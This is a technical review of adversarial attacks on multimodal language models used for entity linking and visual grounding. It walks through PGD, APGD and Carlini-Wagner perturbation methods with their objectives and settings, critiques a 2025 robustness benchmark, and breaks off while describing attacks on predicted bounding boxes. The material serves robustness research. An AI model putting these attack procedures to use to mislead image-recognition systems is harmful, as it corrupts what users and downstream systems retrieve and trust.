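# Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal Language Models in Entity Linking and Visual Grounding

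## Entity linking from images and how perturbations are measured

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. People use such models to name the person, place or thing in a photograph, match it to an entry in a knowledge base such as Wikidata, or mark where it is in the picture. Deliberate changes to the pixels can cause errors in each of these tasks, even when the changes are too small to notice. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Foundation Models for Multimodal Entity Linking* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) illustrates this with an altered photograph of an apple. The open-source MLLM LLaVA got two questions about the apple entirely wrong. It still answered questions about other things in the picture correctly, and it also identified the apple correctly when the question supplied context.

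### The task and its neighbours

Entity linking began as a text task in which a system finds the knowledge-base entry that a name in a sentence (the mention) refers to. Names are often ambiguous. *DeepMEL* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Apple", which may be the company or the fruit. *Enhancing Multimodal Entity Linking with Jaccard Distance-based Conditional Contrastive Learning* (Nguyen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a knowledge base may contain many courts called "Supreme Court". A photograph next to the sentence often resolves the ambiguity. In multimodal entity linking, the system receives both the sentence and the photograph.

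*Multi-Perspective Evidence Synthesis and Reasoning for Unsupervised Multimodal Entity Linking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a mention m as a name, the text around it and an image, and an entity e as a name, a description and, where there is one, an image. Given a set C of candidate entities, the linker returns the e in C with the highest score Φ(m, e). Linkers differ in how they assemble C and how they compute Φ. An attack on the image changes only the image in m.

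Robustness studies distinguish two settings. In image-only linking, the system gets the image and a list of candidates, and in image-plus-text linking it also gets a description. For an MLLM, the two settings differ only in the prompt. Wang and colleagues ask the model which candidate best describes the main object in the image and tell it to answer with that candidate's index. In the second setting, they add the description and tell the model to take it into account.

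Images help less on the standard benchmarks than the apple example might suggest. In *FAST-MEL*, Derrien, Amsaleg and Sébillot (2026) trained a linker on three of them (WikiDiverse, RichpediaMEL and WikiMEL) and then removed the images. Average accuracy fell only from 86.08% to 84.71%, and on WikiDiverse it rose by a little over a point. One reason is that many entities have no picture. Zhou and colleagues counted pictures for only 51% to 61% of the entities in the three datasets. Another is that one picture often accompanies several mentions. Nguyen and colleagues describe a sentence about the actor Doohan that also mentions Star Trek, Scotty and Wikipedia, where a portrait of Doohan helps link his name but may well mislead the linker on Wikipedia. A doctored image could still do harm, because a linker that mixes the image into its score does so whether or not the image is informative.

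Several related tasks also require matching a picture to an entry. In visual entity recognition, the system is given no text mention and must identify which encyclopedia entity a picture shows. *WikiCLIP* (Ning, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system on OVEN, a benchmark with about six million entity names. The system was right for 28.5% of the test pictures whose entities had not appeared in training, compared with a previous best of 25.1%. Accuracy is much higher when systems choose from short candidate lists, but those results can overstate how well they would do with a full encyclopedia.

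Knowledge-based visual question answering asks for a fact that is not in the picture, such as the year in which the pictured bridge opened. The system has to identify the bridge before it can look anything up, so a wrong identification usually means a wrong answer. The two common test sets are InfoSeek, with about 1.3 million image-question-answer triples, and Encyclopedic-VQA, with over 221,000 question-answer pairs on some 16,700 entities, according to *Learning to Search* (2026). *Ground Then Rank* (2026) notes that even strong MLLMs do poorly on such questions without outside sources, particularly when the entity is obscure.

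Entity alignment matches entries across two knowledge graphs, rather than matching a picture to an entry in one graph. *VISPATH* (2026) describes the dataset MMKG, which aligns the graph FB15K with DBpedia and YAGO and gives each entity images and numbers that a matching system can use as evidence.

Finally, a model may be asked to locate something in an image. Given a phrase such as "the man in the red coat", it returns a rectangle around the man. Researchers usually call this visual grounding, though the term also covers naming what an image shows. *VP-MEL* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reverses the task by having the user mark a region of the image, which the system then links to an entity.

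### Two architectures

A dual encoder consists of one network for images and one for text. CLIP, the best-known example, learned from pairs of images and captions to give matching pairs similar vectors, or embeddings. The vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and produces a vector for each patch and one for the whole. To link a picture, the system writes every candidate into a template such as "a photo of" followed by the name, encodes each of these phrases, and compares them with the image by cosine similarity:

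cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system picks the candidate with the highest similarity to the image. If a photograph scores 0.27 with "apple" and 0.24 with "tomato", the system picks apple, and an attacker has to close a gap of 0.03 to change the answer to tomato. For image-plus-text linking, Wang and colleagues encode the description with the text encoder and add its vector to the image vector before comparing the sum with the candidates. The description therefore pulls the sum towards the right entry even when the image vector has moved.

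An MLLM also has a vision encoder, often CLIP's. A small trained network called a projection layer converts the encoder's image vectors into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model processes these together with the prompt and generates its answer token by token. Early models such as Flamingo and BLIP-2 joined a vision encoder to a language model whose weights stayed fixed, and *Ground Then Rank* traces the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families back to that design.

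A dual encoder can be faster than a generative system because it can store the embeddings of all entities in advance. Ning and colleagues report that theirs takes 14.49 milliseconds per picture, against 1,569 for a leading generative system. For robustness, the two designs' shared reliance on a vision encoder matters more than their difference in speed. All information about the picture has to pass through that encoder, so an attack that corrupts its output can cause errors in either design. *Beyond Visual Similarity* (2026) reports that some newer models replace the loose coupling of image and text with direct interaction in one shared space, and results for the older design may not carry over to them.

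### How current linkers work

Most linkers from 2025 and 2026 combine the two architectures by using a lightweight similarity search to find candidates and a language model to choose among them. *MECI* by Peng, Zha and colleagues (2026) encodes mentions and entities with CLIP and averages the cosine similarities of their texts and images, compared both as a whole and in detail. A language model with fixed weights then re-ranks the best candidates as a multiple-choice question. DeepMEL searches Wikidata for 200 candidates and cuts them to five by comparing descriptions. After a vision model has converted the image to text, a language model fills in a cloze sentence. *ThinkLinker* by Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) uses the ranked candidates to start a dialogue with a language model, which refines the link by adding context to the mention.

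Large models make entity linking more accurate but much slower. Derrien and colleagues compared 13 earlier systems with their own. Those that used only encoders chose the right entity in 77.5% to 82.7% of cases, averaged over the datasets for which they had results, while the best system with large models, UniMEL, reached 93.9%. UniMEL took about 1.46 seconds per query, including 1.12 seconds for LLaVA to enrich the query using the image. Derrien and colleagues' own encoder-only linker took 1.26 milliseconds.

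The re-ranking step could in principle catch a misleading picture. Zhou and colleagues pool up to 2,250 candidates from nine searches, and the right entity is in the pool at least 98% of the time. For each query, a language model then writes a small decision tree that raises or lowers the candidates' scores. In their worked example, a candidate that closely resembled the picture lost points because the other evidence did not support it, and the correct entity rose from fifth place to first. Such a rule looks promising against doctored images, but they measured robustness only to missing images. All the accuracies in this account of current linkers were measured on unaltered pictures.

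### Perturbations and their budget

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an image x, computed to make a model err. The usual definition goes back to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Let f be the model, y the right answer and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The attacker solves

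maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value. The constraint says that no value may move by more than ε, the perturbation budget, but it sets no limit on how many values move. (Adversarial training puts a second problem around this one, and looks for the model weights that keep the attacker's maximum low.)

Papers usually give ε as a fraction of 255, because an ordinary image file stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A change of 8 is about 3% of the full range, and most people would not notice it in a photograph. But the attacker may change every value in the image by up to that much, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values. Wang and colleagues use 8/255 as their normal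 setting and 0.2, or 51/255, as their strong one, and changes of that size are plainly visible.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for δ. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for every value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Every value then moves by a small fixed step in the harmful direction, and any value that has left the permitted range goes back to its edge. The procedure repeats:

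x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ]

Here α is the step size, and Π returns values to the permitted range. Wang and colleagues normally use 20 steps of 2/255 each. A value can reach its limit in four steps, which leaves 16 for reversing direction and trying other combinations.

Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD finds the worst perturbation by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images, and found that the final losses hardly differed. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that PGD's performance depends on the step size and the loss function. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) keeps PGD's constraint but adjusts the step size during the attack. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks at intervals whether at least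 three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss. If they have not, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found. Croce and Hein included APGD in a set of four attacks and ran the set on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the gap was more than ten percentage points. Accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

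The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reverses the roles of error and size. PGD fixes the size of the change and makes the error as bad as it can. Carlini-Wagner looks for a small change that produces an error at all:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ + c · g(x + δ), with x + δ a valid image

The term ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, taken over all pixel values together. The function g is the score of the right answer minus the highest score among the wrong answers, so it is positive while the model is right and negative once a wrong answer scores higher. A floor on g keeps the attack from lowering it much further than needed to cause an error. The constant c sets the weight given to causing an error relative to keeping the change small, and Wang and colleagues use 20 for their normal setting and 100 for their strong one. Because the Carlini-Wagner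 attack has no limit ε on the change to each pixel, its "strong" setting does not exactly match the "strong" setting of PGD in strength.

The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning they succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong answer beforehand, such as the entry for Apple Inc., and minimises the loss for that answer instead of maximising the loss for the right one. Targeted attacks are harder to achieve, but they are more worrying in entity linking because the attacker controls which facts the system then retrieves.

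### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs a model's weights to compute its gradients, and an attack that uses the weights is called a white-box attack. Many companies don't release the weights of their commercial models. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on an open model and then tries it on the hidden one. This works to the extent that different models make the same mistakes, and it is usually weaker than a white-box attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. It was 46% accurate under their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% accurate under transfer attacks.

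Attacks on MLLMs often fall between these cases. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations from the cosine scores between the outputs of an image encoder and a text encoder, without using the language model's gradients. They then tested the perturbed images on both MLLMs and dual encoders. Such a test can show that damage to image embeddings carries through to the answer, but not how an MLLM would fare against an attacker who used the whole model to compute the perturbations.

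Evaluations of a defence should include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence, because other attacks have made models look more robust than they were. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. Croce and Hein describe a simpler case, in which a model's outputs were so large that the computed gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. PGD relies on that gradient, so it failed and the model looked robust. Dividing the outputs by a constant, which does not change the model's answers, restored the gradients, and much of the apparent robustness disappeared.

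### Measures

Linking accuracy, also called Hits@1 in papers on entity linking, is the share of mentions or pictures for which the system's first choice is the right entity. Hits@5 is the share for which the right entity is among the first five choices. Clean accuracy is linking accuracy on unaltered images, and accuracy under attack is linking accuracy on perturbed ones. Both depend on the number of candidates. In the comparison by Wang, Yan and colleagues, each list held between 3 and 10 candidates, so random guessing would be right between 10% and 33% of the time. A model whose accuracy drops to 25% under attack may therefore be doing little better than guessing.

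The usual measure of location accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 30 pixels too far to the right. They share 70 × 100 = 7,000 pixels and together cover 13,000, so the IoU is 0.54, and the prediction counts as correct under the common threshold of 0.5. If the shift is 40 pixels, the IoU falls to 6,000 / 14,000, or 0.43, and the prediction counts as wrong. A shift of only 20 pixels both sideways and down also fails, with an IoU of 0.47. An attack can therefore turn a success into a failure by moving a box a few pixels if the box was already near the threshold.

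Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, but studies count it differently. Suppose a model links 80 of 100 pictures correctly. After an untargeted attack, 60 of those 80 are still correct, and the 20 that were wrong at first are still wrong. The success rate is 25% (20 of 80) if a study counts only the pictures the model first linked correctly, and 40% (40 of 100) if it counts every wrong answer across all pictures. If the attack was instead targeted and the model linked 10 of the 100 pictures to the entry the attacker chose, the rate is 10%.

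## Attacks on entity linking: the 2025 benchmark

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published what they describe as the first comprehensive test of entity linking on deliberately altered images. They altered the images in five datasets with three attacks, each at two strengths, and tested nine models on them. Hardly anyone else has attacked entity linking through the image, so most of the evidence comes from this study, which reports some results that look sound and others that cannot be right.

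### The five datasets

Wikidata-MEL has more than 18,000 samples from Wikipedia and Wikidata, most of them about people. Richpedia-MEL has more than 17,000 samples from Wikipedia and Richpedia, a knowledge graph with many pictures. *WikiDiverse* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) collects about 8,000 captioned photographs from the news site Wikinews and links the names in the captions to Wikipedia. *Visual Named Entity Linking* (Sun, Fan and colleagues, 2022) introduces WIKIPerson, built from 48,000 news photographs, each with a box around the person to be identified. *M3EL* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the five, with 79,625 mentions covering films, books, people, sports and general knowledge.

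WIKIPerson's knowledge base holds about 120,000 entities, all of them people, but Wang and colleagues describe the dataset as having about 16 million entities in 13 categories. Sixteen million is the number of Wikipedia entries used for WikiDiverse, so they seem to have mixed up the descriptions of the two datasets. The error does not affect the results, but the paper contains others.

The image-only test also suits WIKIPerson better than WikiDiverse. An MLLM must choose the candidate that best describes the main object in the picture, which is fair for WIKIPerson because the picture is the only thing to link. WikiDiverse has about two names per caption, and many of them do not refer to the main object. Maley and Jadhav (2024), in *Poisoning attempts on Multimodal Entity Linking model*, quote a caption about George W. Bush and Manmohan Singh shaking hands in New Delhi, where the name to be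 linked is New Delhi. A model that picks one of the two men has made no visual error but gets no credit. Low image-only accuracy on WikiDiverse can therefore reflect either a failure to recognise something or a failure to guess which name the annotators had in mind.

### Models and attacks

Wang and colleagues call six of the nine models traditional linkers. ALIGN, CLIP and SigLIP are dual encoders. FLAVA is a single model that handles images, text and combinations of the two. OWL-ViT detects the objects in a picture that match a text query. The sixth is listed in the tables as BLIP, but the paper describes and cites its successor, BLIP-2. The other three models, LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and MiniGPT-4, are MLLMs.

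The attacks are PGD, APGD and Carlini-Wagner, with settings taken from *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (Cui, Aparcedo et al., 2023). The strong setting raises the perturbation budget for PGD and APGD from 8/255 to 51/255 and the number of steps from 20 to 40. For Carlini-Wagner, it raises the number of steps from 50 to 75. Cui and colleagues found that Carlini-Wagner's changes to the image stay imperceptible even in the strong setting, unlike those of PGD and APGD. Carlini-Wagner is therefore the most relevant of the strong attacks for an attacker who wants to escape notice.

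Wang and colleagues computed the perturbations from the similarity scores between images and entity names, without using the MLLMs' language models. The dual encoders and similar models selected entities using the same kind of score, while the MLLMs had to output a candidate's index.

Every attack was untargeted, so the results measure how often a model missed the correct entry but not how often an attacker could have made it select an entry of the attacker's choice.

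### Image-only results

Adding a description of the entity generally raised accuracy under attack, so the attacks should reduce accuracy most in the image-only setting. The table gives the accuracy of the three MLLMs, with CLIP for comparison. It leaves out WIKIPerson, whose MLLM figures are nearly identical to those for Wikidata-MEL.

| Dataset | Model | Unaltered | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 51/255 | Carlini-Wagner, strong |
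|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata-MEL | LLaVA | 61.7% | 45.1% | 42.6% | 37.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 63.5% | 49.5% | 48.0% | 27.7% |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 75.0% | 64.4% | 60.3% | 41.5% |
| | CLIP | 50.1% | 31.4% | 28.3% | 23.2% |
| Richpedia-MEL | LLaVA | 69.0% | 65.7% | 60.4% | 57.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 70.1% | 68.4% | 66.9% | 58.1% |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 74.6% | 70.5% | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| | CLIP | 38.8% | 21.1% | 16.4% | 12.7% |
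| WikiDiverse | LLaVA | 71.7% | 66.2% | 61.5% | 51.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 73.8% | 70.6% | 67.4% | 54.2% |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 77.3% | 73.5% | 68.3% | 54.7% |
| | CLIP | 52.5% | 41.5% | 39.7% | 35.5% |
| M3EL | LLaVA | 40.8% | 37.1% | 36.2% | 22.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 45.9% | 40.8% | 35.4% | 36.6% |
| | MiniGPT-4 | 47.5% | 41.9% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| | CLIP | 32.7% | 19.1% | 16.9% | 14.6% |

The largest losses were on Wikidata-MEL. Under strong Carlini-Wagner, Qwen2.5-VL and CLIP each lost more than half of their correct answers there, and LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 lost around two fifths. But BLIP fell only from 45.4% to 42.7%, and OWL-ViT from 45.3% to 43.8%. No attack at either strength lowered either model's score by more than three points.

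The results on Richpedia-MEL were nearly the reverse. The MLLMs were fairly robust, with LLaVA losing only 3.3 points under normal PGD. OWL-ViT, which had been very stable on Wikidata-MEL, dropped from 33.2% to 16.8% under strong Carlini-Wagner. On M3EL, the MLLMs were right less than half the time even on unaltered images, and the six other models scored between 14.1% and 20.7% under every attack at every strength.

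Wang and colleagues suggest that OWL-ViT's stability on WikiDiverse may come from an architecture suited to diverse data. That is hard to reconcile with its results on M3EL, which includes films, books, sports and people. OWL-ViT lost about half of its correct answers there. BLIP also lost half on M3EL, but almost none on Wikidata-MEL. If these models' architectures made them robust, they would probably be robust on more of the datasets.

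They also report average losses for the six traditional models, which they sort into a robust group (ALIGN, OWL-ViT and BLIP) and a vulnerable one (SigLIP, CLIP and FLAVA). Their results table supports the grouping but not all of the averages. They describe ALIGN as the most robust, with an average loss of 5.1 points, but averaging the six attacks over the five datasets gives 7.9 points, which is worse than OWL-ViT's 5.7 and BLIP's 4.9. The same calculation gives 14.7 for SigLIP, 16.8 for CLIP and 18.8 for FLAVA, each within a point of the reported figure.

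Another oddity is that the budget mattered so little. Going from 8/255 to 51/255 multiplies the permitted change by more than six, but it lowered the average score of the MLLMs in the table by only 3.5 further points under PGD. When Cui and colleagues made the same change for LLaVA on a classification task, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 22.6%. In a few of the benchmark's rows, the strong attack did less damage than the normal one. SigLIP on Wikidata-MEL, for example, scored 40.3% under normal PGD and 43.6% under strong PGD. Any perturbation that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one, so an attack that searches well should never do less damage with the larger budget.

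### Whose gradients?

Wang and colleagues call their attacks white-box, which for a dual encoder should mean computing the gradient through the encoder being tested. They say that an image encoder and a text encoder supply the similarity scores, but they do not name either one. They also do not state whether they perturbed the images separately for each of the nine models or used the same set for all of them.

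The procedure as described cannot have used the model's own encoder for at least one MLLM. LLaVA uses CLIP's vision encoder, so an attacker can compute the cosine scores with CLIP's text encoder. Qwen2.5-VL has its own vision encoder and no matching text encoder, so it has no such score to attack. The images it received were presumably computed on another model, which would make its result that of a transfer attack, usually a weaker kind.

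Cui and colleagues attacked CLIP's encoder to test LLaVA, and EVA-CLIP to test BLIP2 and InstructBLIP, which use it. Their pictures came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs labelled with the objects in them. Three strong attacks cut CLIP's own accuracy from 89.2% to between 0.04% and 6.6%, and EVA-CLIP's from 94.1% to less than 0.3% in every case. Drops this large are normal when an attacker has the gradients of an undefended encoder and a perturbation budget of 51/255.

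Nothing similar happened in the benchmark, though the settings were the same. CLIP still scored 23% to 33% on Wikidata-MEL under the strong attacks. Across all five datasets, the lowest image-only score among the six traditional models was 12.5%. If each model had faced perturbations made with its own gradients, at least some should have scored near zero.

Several things could explain this. All the models may have been given the same images, computed on a single encoder that did not exactly match any of those tested. The release of one shared adversarial dataset is consistent with this. The attack and the test may also have used different sets of labels. Suppose the attack compared each image with the names of all the entities in a dataset, while the test compared it with only a handful of candidates. The attack could then succeed by ranking an unrelated entity above the correct one, even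 though the correct one still ranked above the other candidates in the test. Resizing or compressing the images between the attack and the test would also weaken the perturbations. The published description does not rule out any of these explanations.

The losses do not settle whether the shared encoder was CLIP's either. If it was, LLaVA should have lost more than the other two MLLMs, because it uses a CLIP encoder. It did on M3EL, where it lost 18.4 points under strong Carlini-Wagner, compared with 9.3 for Qwen2.5-VL and 10.6 for MiniGPT-4. But it lost the least of the three on Wikidata-MEL, and all three lost about 20 points on WikiDiverse.

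The uncertainty matters most for BLIP and OWL-ViT, which may look robust only because nobody attacked them properly. They lost just one to three points at a budget of 51/255, yet neither had adversarial training or another defence that would explain such small losses. An attack made for a different encoder would easily explain them. There is strong evidence for this explanation on WIKIPerson, where BLIP's accuracy rose from 30.1% to 35.8% under normal PGD. An attack that followed BLIP's own gradients would not improve its accuracy, and the rise is far larger than chance would produce if the benchmark used the same 6,142-image test set that Wang, Yin and colleagues had used a year earlier.

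The ranking of the attacks is also puzzling. Strong Carlini-Wagner did the most damage in 13 of the benchmark's 15 image-only rows for MLLMs, but Cui and colleagues, using identical parameters, found it the least harmful. In their tests, LLaVA fell from 87.5% to 77.1% under strong Carlini-Wagner, compared with 22.6% under strong PGD and 8.1% under strong APGD. Their ordering makes sense given how the attack works. Both groups set the confidence margin to zero, so the attack's objective does not reward further changes once a wrong label scores as high as the right one in the encoder. An image that CLIP's similarity score only just misclassifies may still contain plenty of information for a language model that reads the separate patch vectors. It is unclear why the benchmark shows the opposite, and Wang and colleagues do not comment on it.

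Researchers could answer most of these questions using the released images. Running them through each candidate encoder should show which one the perturbations were made for, because its accuracy would be close to zero.

### Candidate lists, guessing and sampling

The benchmark does not give the length of its candidate lists, so it is hard to tell how far its accuracies exceed random guessing. For M3EL, however, Wang, Yin and colleagues report in the dataset's documentation that 99.8% of mentions have exactly three candidates. The right entity is first on the list in 55.8% of cases, further down in 29.4%, and missing in 14.8%. Random guessing would be right between 28% and 33% of the time, depending on how one treats the lists without the right entity.

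If the benchmark kept these lists, guessing would score around 30% on M3EL, and the six traditional models did little better than that even before the attacks. Their image-only accuracy on unaltered pictures ran from 28.4% to 38.9%. CLIP's fall from 32.7% to 14.6% therefore began near the guessing level. A perturbation that merely ruined the picture would leave a model guessing. Scores of 14% to 21% are well below that level, so the perturbations must have pushed the models away from the right name. LLaVA's 22.4% under strong Carlini-Wagner is also below the guessing level, but the other MLLM scores on M3EL are not.

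No such argument is available for the remaining datasets, and the benchmark has no control condition with random noise of the same size. The missing control matters most at 51/255, where the damage to the image is plainly visible. Some of the performance loss under strong PGD and APGD could come from lower image quality alone.

Candidate order is a further complication for the MLLMs, which answer with an index. *Agnus LLM* (Noullet, Ourgani and colleagues) lists sensitivity to candidate order as one of the obstacles to using language models for entity disambiguation. On M3EL, a model that always answered with the first index would score 55.8%, more than any of the three MLLMs scored on unaltered images. A model that tends to choose the first index when it cannot interpret the image would therefore keep much of its accuracy under attack. Wang and colleagues do not mention shuffling the lists.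 If they did not shuffle them, the scores under attack partly measure any such tendency to choose the first index.

Other results on WIKIPerson cast some doubt on the benchmark's unaltered accuracies. Sun and colleagues had CLIP, without any further training, match each person to one of about 120,000 names, and it was right 43.9% of the time. In the benchmark, CLIP was right 33.7% of the time, presumably with a far shorter list, since 120,000 names would not fit in an MLLM's prompt. With the same encoder and images, shortening the list cannot lower accuracy, because an entity that scores higher than all the others in the knowledge base also scores higher than any subset of them. In the paper on M3EL, CLIP's accuracy on WIKIPerson was 87.3%, and Wang, Yin and colleagues attribute such high scores to the boxes around the people. Cropping to the box or using a different version of CLIP might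 explain part of the gap, but 33.7% is still a strangely low baseline and raises the question of whether the encoder was working as intended before any attack.

Wang and colleagues set the MLLMs' temperature to 0.75, so each model drew its answers at random according to the probabilities it assigned, after some sharpening. They averaged three runs and gave no error bars. With sampling, accuracy can fall even when the model's most probable answer stays the same. Suppose a model draws the right index 90% of the time for a clean picture and 60% of the time for the perturbed one. Its measured accuracy falls by 30 points, but at temperature zero it would answer correctly both times and the attack would have no effect. Some of the reported damage to MLLMs could therefore be lost confidence in an answer that is still the most probable one. The opposite also occurs, when the most probable answer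 has changed but the model still sometimes draws the right one.

The WikiDiverse test set has 1,570 mentions, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 points at 60% accuracy. A gap of two or three points between models or attacks is therefore weak evidence that they differ, but a loss of 20 points is much too large to be sampling error.

### Errors in the reporting

The most serious fault is in the MLLM table, where the image-only results for Wikidata-MEL and WIKIPerson are almost identical. Each dataset has 21 figures, covering unaltered images and six attacks for each of three models. Twenty of the 21 match to the first decimal place, and the other, for Qwen under strong PGD, is 48.0% in one dataset and 48.4% in the other. Datasets with different photographs and different candidates would not match this closely by chance, so one set of results is presumably a copy of the other, and nothing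 in the paper shows which is the original. These results include the largest image-only loss of any undefended model, Qwen2.5-VL's fall from 63.5% to 27.7%.

OWL-ViT's results contain a smaller duplication. Its seven image-only figures for Richpedia-MEL are identical to its seven for M3EL, so at least one set must be wrong. This weakens the contrast between OWL-ViT's steadiness on Wikidata-MEL and its large losses on these two datasets, since it may be that only one of those losses is real.

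The text then misreads the table. In the passage on linking with image and text, it reports three losses that belong to the image-only columns:

| Loss as given in the text | Image-only loss in the table | Image-plus-text loss in the table |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, WikiDiverse, strong Carlini-Wagner: 20.1 | 20.1 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, WIKIPerson, strong Carlini-Wagner: 35.8 | 35.8 | 36.7 |
| MiniGPT-4, M3EL, strong APGD: 11 | 11.0 | 24.8 |

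Using the wrong columns hardly affects the result for Qwen2.5-VL, but it changes the conclusion for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Wang and colleagues fault LLaVA for its weak defence when text is present and praise MiniGPT-4 as the most robust model. With the right columns, LLaVA's loss is half as large as stated and MiniGPT-4's is more than twice as large. In the same passage, they write that every model lost more than 36 points on WIKIPerson under the strong Carlini-Wagner attack, but only Qwen2.5-VL did. The other two lost 28.1 and 32.7. Elsewhere they call LLaVA stable on Wikidata-MEL, where the table shows it lost 24.3 points.

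Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, repeats one of these figures in its catalogue of vulnerabilities. Its entry on the attack, *Multimodal Linking Visual Insecurity*, gives as its example result the loss of 35.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL on WIKIPerson, a number from the duplicated block. The entry also calls the perturbations imperceptible while listing the budget of 0.2 among the settings. It does note that no independent reproduction is documented. No replication or corrected version of the benchmark seems to have come out since.

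### What can still be concluded

The basic finding holds despite the duplicated block. All three MLLMs linked fewer pictures correctly under every attack, at both strengths, on every dataset. With that block excluded, the strong Carlini-Wagner attack lowered their accuracy by 9.3 to 22.6 points when they had only the image. These drops are too large to be sampling error, and they occurred even though the attack did not involve the language model. The block probably records a real experiment on one of its two datasets. If so, losses of 24 to 36 points occurred on pictures mostly or entirely of people, and only the dataset label is in doubt.

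The comparisons between models are much weaker. Because it is unclear which model's gradients were used to create the adversarial images, robust models cannot be distinguished from those the attack missed. This leaves the robustness claims for BLIP and OWL-ViT unsupported and also undermines the ranking of the MLLMs. MiniGPT-4 came first on unaltered images in every dataset, ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, a newer and generally much more capable model. That result is surprising enough to need confirmation. The ranking of the attacks conflicts with that of Cui and colleagues, who describe their procedure more clearly.

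These perturbations are a fairly mild test, so the scores under attack, such as 58% on Richpedia-MEL, are probably higher than they would be against a determined attacker. When Cui and colleagues attacked the encoder that each MLLM actually used, strong APGD brought all three of their models below 9% on COCO without added context. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also reports near-zero performance for undefended MLLMs under attack. Neither study tested entity linking, and a model choosing from a short list is more likely to guess correctly than one answering freely. But there is no obvious reason why linking a picture to an entry should be safer than naming what is in it.

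### Other attacks on entity linking

Other work on attacking entity linkers mostly targets text. In a student project, Maley and Jadhav altered the captions in WikiDiverse but not the images. They attacked GEMEL, a linker in which a small trained network feeds image features to a language model, which then generates the entity's name. GEMEL's prompt includes a few solved examples from the training data, so poisoned data can mislead the model through the prompt as well as through training.

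Swapping in similar words or garbling characters in 40% of the data lowered accuracy only slightly, from 82.4% to between 79.2% and 81.2%. A method called CLARE masks part of a sentence, has a language model fill the gap, and keeps the fillings that read naturally and mislead the target model. In the caption about the handshake in New Delhi, it described the two men as shaking hands "awkwardly" and changed Hyderabad House to the Hyderabad Institute. Altering 10% of the data with CLARE lowered accuracy to 75.6%, and altering 40% lowered it to 71.9%. The photographs were left intact but did not make up for the altered text. Maley and Jadhav tested one linker on one dataset with 1,570 test mentions, so the smallest differences could be noise, but the ten-point loss is too large to be explained that way.

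*Hv-attack* resembles the benchmark more closely because it adds imperceptible perturbations to a user's image and changes nothing else in the system. However, it targets a model that retrieves documents before answering, so entity linking is at most an intermediate step.

*Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026) uses no images. It studies systems that answer questions from a knowledge graph by linking the names in a question to entries in the graph and then following relations from those entries. Its two main attacks reword the relation or rearrange the question. Rewording the relation leaves every name unchanged, so the starting entries stay the same and a wrong answer points to a fault after the linking step. The study also swaps the named entity for another, but treats this as a diagnostic, not an attack, because the correct answer changes with the name. To confirm that the attacks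 had not changed the correct answer, it checked the underlying database query, and 94.1% of the rewritten questions passed.

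## Attacks on models that locate objects and screen elements

Results of attacks on models that locate objects and screen elements are easier to interpret than those of the entity-linking benchmark, because researchers usually computed each perturbation on the same model they tested. These models output a position instead of an entry, and the format of that position affects which attacks work.

### Two ways to corrupt a box

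Most MLLMs write a box as text instead of using a separate component to draw it. For example, a model might give the box's corners as (412, 230) and (518, 377), with the image's width and height each scaled from 0 to 1000. Some models, such as KOSMOS-2, have extra tokens for positions, while others, such as MiniGPT-v2, use ordinary numerals. Both kinds learn to write boxes the same way they learn to write sentences, by predicting each token from the image, the prompt and the tokens before it.

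An attacker can interfere at two points. One is the image embedding. If f is the vision encoder, the attacker looks for the change δ that moves its output as far as possible from the original:

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂²

This takes only the encoder's weights, and the attacker doesn't need to know the user's request or the correct box. The other point is the text of the box. Given a request t and the tokens b₁ to b_L of the correct box, the attacker makes those tokens less probable:

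minimise Σ log p(b_j | b₁ … b_(j−1), x + δ, t)

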